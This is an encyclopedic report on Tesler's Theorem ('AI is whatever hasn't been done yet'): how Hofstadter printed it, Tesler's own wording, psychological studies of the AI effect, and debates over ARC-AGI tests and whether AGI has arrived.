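# Tesler's Theorem and the AI Effect: Origin, Misquotation and Use in Judging AI Forecasts

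## What did Larry Tesler say, and what did Hofstadter print?

Tesler's Theorem is an aphorism about artificial intelligence (AI). The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". He credited it to a friend, the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and named it after him. He put "Theorem" in quotation marks, a sign that it was not proved or meant to be. Tesler accepted the credit, but he writes in his *CV* that what he actually said was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". This report calls the first version the printed wording and the second Tesler's wording.

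Both sentences are about the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence, or its solution as AI, once a machine can do it. Tesler made his remark before the effect had that name, and he describes it as his formulation of what "others have since called" the AI effect. Wikipedia's article *AI effect*, in a copy from March 2026, gives chess, speech recognition and image interpretation as examples of tasks that were once considered signs of intelligence and are now often considered routine computation. The article uses the wording Hofstadter printed as a slogan for the effect.

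### Two friends at Stanford

Larry Tesler (1945–2020) is best known for cut, copy and paste, which he developed with a colleague in the 1970s at Xerox PARC, the copier company's research center in Palo Alto. He worked at Apple from 1980 to 1997 and became its chief scientist. Before Xerox and Apple, he worked on AI at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence G. “Larry” Tesler* (2013), he recalled taking contracts from the lab from about 1966, joining its staff when a recession in 1968 left his consulting business without work, and leaving in June 1970. He worked mostly on programs that dealt with ordinary language, for Ken Colby, a psychiatrist interested in using computers in therapy.

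Colby's group had practical reasons to ask what counts as intelligence. Tesler explained in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Larry Tesler* (2016) that Colby wanted to find out how much a program could do without any intelligence, just by pretending. Some of Tesler's friends in the group wrote PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient. PARRY searched the questioner's input for trigger words and replied with something bizarre when it found one. Paranoid patients often give irrelevant answers, so the act hid the program's lack of understanding. Hofstadter later printed a conversation between PARRY and a program that played a psychotherapist, in the same chapter as Tesler's Theorem.

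Hofstadter and Tesler met in 1961, in Tesler's first week as a Stanford student, and were still friends fifty years later. Hofstadter had grown up on the campus and had programmed the university's only computer while still in high school. In a 2009 anecdote in Jsoftware's *APL Quotations and Anecdotes*, he lists Tesler among the small band of "recursion-crazed math nuts" who spent their days and nights around the Burroughs 220 computer in the basement of Encina Hall. A remark could easily have passed between them without anyone writing it down.

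Hofstadter took a doctorate in physics and then wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about how a mind can arise from mindless parts. Chapter XVIII surveys AI up to the late 1970s. Hofstadter thought that thinking machines were possible but would be hard to build. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls Hofstadter's forecast that only a generally intelligent program would ever beat everyone at chess.

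### Page 601

The remark appears on page 601 of the printed book, under the heading "A Brief History of AI". Hofstadter has been describing the awe people felt at early computers. He notes that hardly anyone feels that thrill now, though the computers of his own day do far more sophisticated things. The phrase "Giant Electronic Brain" survives only as a camp cliché from the era of Flash Gordon. He finds it a bit sad that people get used to things so fast.

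Hofstadter then generalizes that once someone has programmed a mental function, people soon stop considering it an essential ingredient of "real thinking". He writes that the core of intelligence is "always in that next thing which hasn't yet been programmed". He calls this Tesler's Theorem because Larry Tesler first proposed it to him, and he words it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

The slogan doesn't quite match the explanation before it. The explanation describes how people keep redefining the core of intelligence as something machines haven't yet done, whereas the slogan is about AI and doesn't mention people. A more natural one-line summary would be "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Someone who reads the whole paragraph gets Tesler's idea more or less intact, but the theorem is usually quoted as the last line alone, which expresses a different idea.

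Hofstadter credits Tesler with proposing the idea, but he gives no date or place and doesn't claim that the slogan repeats Tesler's words. The quotation marks around it could mark a quotation or just set off the statement of the theorem. Calling the slogan a misquotation may therefore be a little unfair to Hofstadter.

### The sentence generator

Hofstadter returns to the theorem later in the chapter, under the heading "Images of What Thought Is", this time in connection with a program he had written to compose English sentences. Its grammar was a network. The program starts at one point, follows an arrow to the next, and adds a word of the kind the arrow specifies, such as a noun or a verb. Where an arrow specifies a whole phrase, the program goes through a smaller network for that kind of phrase and then returns to where it left off. A phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind,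 so a fairly small network can produce sentences of any length. Hofstadter thought the results good enough to print some of them among sentences by human writers and let his readers guess which were which.

A person who knew nothing about computers might well have taken such sentences for the product of thought. Hofstadter applies Tesler's Theorem to the case, since a machine now performed this mental function and it no longer looked like intelligence. He agrees that the program was not intelligent. It had a grammar and a stock of words but no knowledge of what the words stand for.

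This changes how page 601 reads. Taken alone, the passage about lost awe sounds like an AI enthusiast's complaint about critics who refuse to be impressed, similar to well-known complaints by the AI researchers John McCarthy and Rodney Brooks and the historian Pamela McCorduck. In the later passage, the unimpressed person is the programmer, who knows exactly what is inside the program, and he thinks he is right. Hofstadter's theorem describes how people's judgments shift, but he does not hold that every such shift is unfair.

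### Tesler's side of it

The evidence for Tesler's wording comes from Tesler himself. In November 2009 he wrote in a comment on Wikipedia that he knew of no place where anyone quoted him correctly. In a second comment, in October 2010, he dated the remark "I think in the late sixties" and explained that he had been defining intelligence, not AI, and that his definition covered animals as well as machines. On his CV he dates it "ca. 1970" and explains that many people define humanity partly by "our allegedly unique intelligence", so when a machine or an animal turns out to have some ability, "those people say" the ability must count as something else.

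The CV page lists a book with a publication date of May 2020, three months after Tesler's death, so either he entered the book in advance or somebody else has edited the page since. This matters little, because the Wikipedia comments match the page on the point in dispute.

This account rests entirely on Tesler's memory, some forty years later, of a sentence he once spoke. No letter, memo or recording from the time is known. The dates are plausible, since "the late sixties" and "ca. 1970" both fall in or right next to his years at the AI Lab. He did not mention the remark when he described those years to the Computer History Museum in 2013, or when he described them again at the opening of the 2016 interview.

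The interviews show that Tesler's memory of the period could be wrong. In 2013 he said that Jim Warren, who later started the West Coast Computer Faire, was a math teacher who hardly knew what computers were until Tesler took him to the AI Lab to see the game Spacewar!. Tesler withdrew this story in a note to the 2016 transcript. Warren had told him that he was already working as a computer graphics programmer when they met, and Tesler concluded that he had confused Warren with someone else. He could also have confused two phrasings of the theorem.

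The idea in the printed wording was also circulating at about the same time. *Quote*, a history of such sayings posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list in June 2024, has an entry for 1971 in which the AI researcher Donald Michie credits a colleague, Bertram Raphael, with saying that AI is a collective name for problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". That is close to the printed wording and predates Hofstadter's book by eight years. Hofstadter may have heard both sayings and combined them, or Tesler may have worded his differently on different occasions. There is no direct evidence for either guess.

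Hofstadter's explanation on page 601 makes Tesler's account of what he meant quite believable. The explanation is about intelligence, and Hofstadter wrote it within about ten years of the conversation, three decades before Tesler's complaint on Wikipedia. Nothing else comes as close to a record from the time. As for Tesler's exact words, the evidence supports little more than "probably something like this".

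By then the printed wording had long been in circulation. Tesler's list of citations of the theorem includes a 1992 book on real-time systems, a 1994 book on computer technology and a 2005 discussion on the website Slashdot. The 1999 edition of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* kept the sentence, but Hofstadter didn't revise the body of the book for that edition, so this is not evidence that he had considered and rejected Tesler's version.

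### What the change of wording does

Suppose someone lists five tasks that seem to require intelligence, and machines can already do the first two.

| Task | Can a machine do it? | By the printed wording | By Tesler's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a column of figures | Yes | No longer AI | Not intelligence |
| Playing chess | Yes | No longer AI | Not intelligence |
| Finding the way home across strange country | No | Still AI | Intelligence |
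| Translating a poem | No | Still AI | Intelligence |
| Settling a quarrel | No | Still AI | Intelligence |

The printed wording is most naturally read as describing a field of research. Suppose AI researchers have three problems left, one of which is translating poems. If one of them builds a machine that does this next year, they will have two problems left, and translation will no longer be part of AI. That may frustrate the researchers, whose successes stop counting as AI, but it isn't paradoxical, and it leaves open whether the machines are intelligent. Someone could believe that the chess machine is very intelligent and that chess is, for that very reason, finished as a research problem.

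Tesler's wording is about intelligence as a property and who has it. It implies that once a machine learns to play chess, playing chess no longer shows intelligence in anyone. A human grandmaster therefore stops showing intelligence by playing, without having changed in any way.

Taken as a definition, the sentence has a stranger consequence, which a little notation brings out. Let *T* be the set of all the tasks on the list, and let *M(t)* be the set of those that machines can do at date *t*. Tesler's wording then defines intelligence at that date as everything in *T* that is not in *M(t)*:

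*I(t)* = *T* ∖ *M(t)*

To find out how much intelligence machines have at date *t*, look for the tasks that are in both sets, the ones that machines can do and that count as intelligence:

*M(t)* ∩ *I(t)* = *M(t)* ∩ (*T* ∖ *M(t)*) = ∅

The overlap is empty for every date and every possible *M(t)*, whether machines can do two of the tasks or four. If they come to do all five, *I(t)* is empty too, and nobody has any intelligence, including humans. "Machine intelligence" is therefore impossible at every date. This follows from the definition alone, so no achievement by a machine could count against this conclusion.

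The full definition also excludes tasks that animals can do. If *A* is the set of those tasks, then *I(t)* = *T* ∖ (*M(t)* ∪ *A*). Homing pigeons can do the third task, so it doesn't count as intelligence even if no machine can do it. That leaves the tasks that only humans can do, which suits people who use the word "intelligence" to set humans apart, first from animals and now from machines.

The two wordings agree only if "AI" means a machine that really is intelligent. In that sense, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" also implies that no existing machine qualifies. People use "AI" in both senses, often in the same conversation, which is probably one reason so few of those who quote the wordings are bothered by the difference. The usual definition of the AI effect covers both Tesler's wording, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence, and the printed one, in which a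 solution stops counting as AI.

Tesler attributed the view in his sentence to "those people" and did not hold it himself. His reason for leaving the AI Lab also suggests this. In 2013 he recalled realizing that it would be a long time before computers could do "anything that I would consider intelligent". He thought it might take 25 or 50 years, or longer than he would live, and he wanted to make things that people could use right away. His estimate was pessimistic, but it assumed that a computer could one day do something he would call intelligent, which the definition in his theorem rules out.

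## What evidence is there that people redefine intelligence when machines succeed?

Much of the evidence comes from AI researchers and people close to them, who have complained about the habit since the 1970s. Pamela McCorduck made the complaint twice in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. In the 1979 edition, she writes that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". In the second edition, from 2004, she describes an "odd paradox" in which other fields take over AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Her first remark is about intelligence, as in Tesler's wording, while her second is about the field, as in the printed wording.

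Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Wired* in March 2002 that people tend to regard a system as mere computation once they understand how it works. This is slightly different from redefining intelligence when machines succeed, because a program can work for years before most people understand it.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", usually gets the credit for the snappiest version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", but the evidence that he said it is weak. O'Toole (2024), in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, a history of such sayings, found nobody crediting McCarthy with the line before October 2011, when he had just died. Books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman repeat the credit, and all three cite the same 2012 article. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute had already told HPCwire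 (2000) nearly the same thing: "As soon as something works, it's no longer considered artificial intelligence". Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, also credits McCarthy with the name "AI effect", but that claim, too, dates from after his death.

By the 1980s, the complaint that people redefine intelligence when machines succeed was a stock joke. O'Toole lists ten versions from 1982 to 1988, including "If it's useful, it isn't AI" and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI".

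All these people were probably noticing something real, but they were insiders, and none of them measured anything. Many had spent their careers on the kind of program that critics dismissed, so they had reason to remember the critics. Different people also made these criticisms at different times. If one person said in 1960 that chess requires thought, and another said in 1997 that a chess computer doesn't think, neither has redefined anything. Showing that people redefine intelligence would require the opinions of the same people, or at least similar people, before and after a machine succeeded.

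Some people may not notice the AI. *Winning car needs no driver*, a news article that reports the same complaint from AI experts, points out that the machine intelligence inside most systems is largely invisible, so people take it for granted. Someone who has never thought about how a bank reads checks, for example, hasn't changed their mind about whether reading takes intelligence.

### Technologies that lost the label

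Symbolic mathematics is a fairly clear example of a technology that was no longer considered AI because it worked. Early AI researchers wanted programs that could factor polynomials, integrate and differentiate. According to O'Toole, they made such good progress that the subject stopped being part of AI and became a branch of the study of algorithms.

Speech recognition is a less clear case. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts its history in *Between the Booms*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. In the 1970s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, classed its speech program as AI, but IBM did not consider its own speech project AI. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to encode knowledge of language in rules and instead trained a statistical model on a huge collection of text to predict the next word. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five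 thousand, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. The same basic approach later produced dictation software for home computers and, in 2011, the speech recognition in Apple's Siri. The successful approach therefore didn't lose the AI label because it succeeded, since IBM had never considered it AI.

Something similar happened with character recognition. From the mid-1980s Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, using data from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into its check-reading machines. When that work began, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks, which favored programs that manipulate symbols. They had returned by 1995, when a new textbook that soon became the standard gave them one of its 27 chapters, but researchers who worked on them often preferred the name "machine learning". The AI winter, the slump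 in funding and interest after the 1980s boom, had also made "artificial intelligence" an embarrassing label for a product.

That embarrassment also explains another of Haigh's cases, expert systems, which are programs that automate a complex process by applying encoded rules. They were the great commercial hope of the 1980s. After the crash, companies kept the basic idea but called it "business logic". The AI effect therefore can't be the whole explanation for why technologies lose the AI label, because expert systems lost it through disappointment rather than success.

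Technologies do lose the AI label, roughly as the printed wording suggests, but this is poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind about intelligence, because a manager may rename an expert system simply out of concern for the budget.

### Arithmetic in intelligence tests

Intelligence tests are better evidence, because the people who design them have to decide what counts as intelligence. Numerical calculation was prominent in early tests, such as the Primary Mental Abilities tests that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1938. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, reports that psychologists downgraded calculation later in the century, partly because calculating machines had spread. If that is right, experts revised their idea of human intelligence partly because of a machine, which is very close to what Tesler described.

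Kabbach argues that people reserve the word "intelligent" for abilities that are both valuable and rare, an explanation that doesn't involve wounded pride. Calculators make correct arithmetic available to almost everyone, so being good at sums no longer distinguishes anyone, even though correct sums are as useful as ever. He suggests that search engines may be doing the same to encyclopedic knowledge, and he expects language models to have similar effects.

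However, the historical claim is third-hand. Kabbach takes it from a 1984 work by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who cites a 1979 work by John Horn. Test designers could also have had reasons other than the calculator for caring less about arithmetic, and counting the arithmetic questions in successive tests would not by itself show which reasons mattered.

### The Stanford experiments

In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants, that directly tested whether news about AI changes people's standards. They had noticed that when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, people who discussed it seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. One possible explanation came from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. AI may have become one of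 those other groups.

The first study sorted twenty human attributes, listed in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), into two kinds. AI seems to share ten of them, including using logic, using language, remembering things and doing computations. The other ten seem distinctively human, including having a sense of humor, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the others.

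In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Further studies tested other explanations. One was that thinking of anything nonhuman in human terms, AI or not, changed readers' ratings. Another was demand, where participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The effect held up, and in the last study merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce it. Santoro and Monin called it the "AI effect", though it is narrower than the effect that already had that name.

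The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI. But participants who had just read about AI's progress rated logic and language as just as essential to being human as the other participants did, and they rated other abilities as more essential. This is a problem for citing these studies as proof of Tesler's Theorem, because in Tesler's wording an ability stops counting as intelligence once a machine acquires it.

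The bigger limitation is that Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone could decide after reading about AI that love matters more than they had thought, and still consider a chess program highly intelligent. Tesler connected the two ideas, since he was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, but rating how essential a trait is to being human doesn't measure what someone counts as intelligence. The participants also answered right after reading, so the studies can't show a lasting change of mind. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that they collected the data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether regular users still feel threatened. Neither that summary nor Simmons's article gives the size of the effect, which matters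 because a sample this large can make even a tiny difference statistically detectable.

### Robots that think and act

A related study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found something like the opposite pattern in three experiments with 920 participants, all Chinese. It divided the mind into agency, the capacity to think and act, and experience, the capacity to feel.

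In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated how essential abilities such as planning, communication and thought are for humans, on a seven-point scale where higher meant more essential. The average was 4.65 in the first group, 5.20 in the second and 5.01 in the third. The gap between the first two groups is 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

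The second experiment repeated the comparison and added ratings of experience. Ratings of agency fell again, from 5.27 to 4.85, while those of experience hardly changed (6.19 and 6.12).

| | Santoro and Monin | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | AI advances against trees, or no article | Capable robots against limited robots |
| Abilities machines seem to have | No change | Rated less essential |
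| Abilities machines seem to lack | Rated more essential | No change |

In both cases, ratings for the abilities that machines seem to lack rose relative to ratings for the ones they seem to have. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to method, arguing that earlier studies used abilities people have long associated with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, so the ratings had little room to fall. This is only partly convincing, because Santoro and Monin's list also included logic, language and communication. Xu and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that the ratings for experience could have risen in both of their own groups because both read about robots.

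The scale may matter more than either. It ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". Someone who has just learned that robots are good at planning might reasonably decide that planning is essential for robots too, and choose an answer closer to the middle without thinking planning any less important for people. The averages stayed above the midpoint in every group.

Xu and colleagues also tested the motive. In the second experiment, they measured how far participants felt that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and this feeling accounted for about a fifth of the drop. In the third, they manipulated the feeling. After reading about progress in robotics, some participants read that robots' behavior showed an agency like ours, and others read that the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The first group rated agency at 4.63 and the second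 at 4.84. A threat to human distinctiveness seems to play a modest part.

People don't always respond to human-like machines by defending what makes humans special. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes experiments in which participants who saw robots display emotional behavior, such as dancing, became more willing to support treating workers inhumanely, such as by replacing their meals with shakes. They apparently came to see people as more like machines. When the robots had extreme abilities unlike any human's, participants instead saw real people as more human.

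### The label comes back

Companies now label almost any product they can as AI, which they couldn't do if AI meant only what hasn't been done yet. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of software design, describes products that display their AI features prominently and decorate them with images of magic, which hide how the features work. If Brooks was right that people stop seeing a system as intelligent once they understand it, hiding how the features work might help them keep the AI label.

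The term "AI" came back into favor quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes a 2021 book by the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who thought that many machine learning experts would be surprised and possibly irritated to hear their work called AI. Haigh thinks this was already false when the book came out. Wooldridge also wrote that internet chatbots running on canned scripts "are not AI", though chatbots of a very different kind are now what most people mean by the term. Haigh attributes the revival to popular culture, since "machine learning" sounds technical and everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, which would make it unsurprising that its use follows fashion.

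The printed wording therefore poorly describes how people use "AI" now. Tesler's wording fits better, because people who call a language model AI still argue about whether it is intelligent. In June 2026 a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *History of AI and Internet* insisted that language models "do NOT think. Rather they COMPUTE", almost exactly the reaction Brooks described in 2002.

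Researchers are skeptical too. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Most were academics, and their fields included language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent.

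At first sight this looks like Tesler's Theorem at work, but the respondents' reasons don't fit it very well. Højer and colleagues asked which criteria mattered for intelligence and which ones current systems lacked:

| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
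| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Most of these researchers counted problem solving as part of intelligence, although only a third thought that machines lacked it. If they defined intelligence as whatever machines can't do, problem solving should have been near the bottom of their list and embodiment (having a place in the physical world) near the top. They were also less skeptical about future systems built on similar technology, which is odd if they redefine intelligence whenever machines succeed.

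A single survey can't rule out that respondents had already changed their criteria for intelligence. They might, for example, have put less weight on reasoning in 2015, when fewer people worried that a machine could do it. They were also judging the models of late 2024, which were far weaker than today's. Asking the same people the same questions now would be a much better test. Many of them said the models lacked reasoning and generalization, so they would have to either accept that the models have improved or name something else that is missing.

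## When is redefinition a mistake, and when is it a correction?

Suppose a critic says that playing chess well takes intelligence, then decides it doesn't once a machine can do it. This looks like moving the goalposts, or changing the standard for success after someone has met it. The usual explanation is that the critic wants to keep intelligence for humans. Santoro and Monin's experiments support this a little, since participants valued distinctively human traits more after reading about AI.

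But the critic may also have learned something. Chess interested AI researchers largely as a proxy for some wider ability. If a machine can play chess without that ability, chess was a poor proxy, and the critic is right to drop it.

Someone may badly want humans to be special and still be right that a chess machine isn't intelligent, so it is better to examine the objections than the motives. Critics usually object either that we know how the machine does its task or that it can't do anything else.

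### "We know how it works"

Alan Turing described the first of these reactions in a 1948 report, under the heading "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". If we can explain and predict a thing's behavior, he wrote, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them had found out its rules. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) interprets this to mean that Turing expected experts to explain machine intelligence away. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as the judges in his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

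Turing was describing a temptation, and he didn't say which of the two people was right. Used as an argument against machine intelligence, the reaction would also count against human intelligence. Neuroscientists may one day explain how the brain works, and if an explanation is enough to rule out intelligence, humans would then no longer count as intelligent.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave a version of this reply in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Many commentators said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of possible moves. McDermott answered that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. He imagined a grandmaster who works by comparing the current position with 10,000 positions he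 has studied. The grandmaster isn't aware of the comparisons, so the right one "just occurs" to him and we call it insight, but we would call a computer blind if it did the same thing and left a record of 10,000 laborious comparisons.

McDermott's reply is convincing, but an explanation of how a machine works can still be a good reason to think less of it. Once you know that PARRY, the program that played a paranoid patient, searches for trigger words, you can predict that it will give a useless answer to a sensible question that contains none. This predictable failure counts against PARRY. If we couldn't predict such failures from a machine's mechanism, the mechanism would give us no reason to deny that the machine is intelligent.

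People still use the argument from explanation. Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), contrasts human minds, whose workings we don't fully understand, with language models, which engineers build to predict the next piece of text. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence. To establish artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the versatility of a human mind, he would want behavior that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

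No machine could meet this condition, because a machine does everything through its mechanism. Vannacci's premise is also doubtful. We can know that engineers trained a model to predict text without knowing how it found a particular proof, just as we can know about natural selection without knowing how Kasparov chose a move.

### "It can't do anything else"

McDermott nevertheless agreed that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, or was at most a "little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could win at chess, but it couldn't recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

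Turing was happy with chess as an early test of machine intelligence, but some critics never accepted it. Gonçalves recounts that in 1949 they dismissed it as rule-bound and, led by Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, demanded mastery of language instead. Machines didn't play chess well until decades later, so these critics weren't changing the test because a machine had passed it.

Chess had seemed a good sign of intelligence because people who play it well can also do many other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play well without those other abilities, so chess is a poor sign of general intelligence in a machine. It can still be a decent sign in a person, because people who play well still have the other abilities. Under Tesler's wording, by contrast, chess would no longer count as intelligence in people either.

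Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, based on a 2014 lecture, traces the problem to how researchers defined their field. Marvin Minsky had described AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Researchers therefore tested whether machines did the tasks well, and the machines often did so without much intelligence because their builders had given them so much knowledge of the task. Hernández-Orallo suggests that it was really Deep Blue's team, helped by a powerful computer, that beat Kasparov. For general systems, he wanted tests of abilities, including the ability to learn tasks new to the system.

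A test can also have a misleading name. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites the General Language Understanding Evaluation, on which machines had outscored people. Similar results led to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Mitchell argues that these tests cover very limited versions of the skills they are named after, and that many let machines learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. She also warns against treating every narrow success as a first step toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

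Standards can fall as well as rise. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, recalls that early researchers judged machine translation by how far it was from perfect, whereas by 2017 most people used it to get the gist of web pages and judged it by how far it was from useless. Darwiche calls this "moving the goalposts", though people usually accuse AI's critics of moving them the other way, by raising the standard. He approves of the looser standard because it made useful products possible, as long as nobody confuses them with what the field set out to build. A critic who says "that isn't what we meant by translation" may therefore be defending the old standard, not inventing a harder one.

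These arguments were about the systems of their time, and general-purpose models have since made the charge of narrowness much weaker. Deep Blue couldn't discuss its own game, whereas conversation is one of the things language models do best. By July 2026 a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Mitchell's worry about shortcuts holds up better, because a model trained on vast amounts of data may have seen something very similar to the test.

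### Chollet's puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to design a test on which this kind of preparation wouldn't help. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how good it is at any particular task. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. The test taker sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

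The test remained difficult for AI for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. Chollet responded that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released a harder set of puzzles in March 2025, but shortcuts became a problem here too. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC color code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The model was presumably trained on plenty of ARC data. The foundation still argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that how well models reasoned depended on what they already knew.

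Its next test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, where the player has to discover even the aim. The scoring rewards efficiency. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's basic score for that level is:

(*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore gets 25%. Leading models scored below 1% overall in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

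### Is human-level AI already here?

While ARC Prize kept replacing its tests, other researchers tried to set a permanent standard. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain that the term AGI has become "a constantly moving goalpost". They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of testing people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it.

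A fixed list makes it much harder to change the standard quietly, although somebody still had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that people who use such a definition should disclose those choices, even though the theory behind it wasn't written to judge AI. Counting only 100% as AGI is rather strict. A deaf professor would lose marks for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude she lacked general intelligence.

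In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, they think critics hold machines to standards they would never apply to a person, such as making no mistakes or mastering every subject. They also don't think intelligence requires a body, and point out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert performance (such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields), and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third.

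Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues had lowered the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, they argue, high test scores aren't enough, because developers can train models for the tests. They add that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set up and check their work.

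Part of this argument now looks weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of the problems were obscure. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge has since worked with Anthropic's Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' point about AI's dependence on people is still stronger, since Alpöge was involved and somebody had to state the problem precisely first.

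The disagreement is partly about words. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to the *Nature* article, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The disagreement is also about which humans to compare machines with. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels uses people skilled at the task, and Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that by this measure even the 2025 update put AI only at "emerging" AGI, below "competent". Machines would rate much higher in a comparison with randomly chosen adults.

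The release of Astra intensified the argument. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-wrote the ten-ability definition, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of instead using a list of requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

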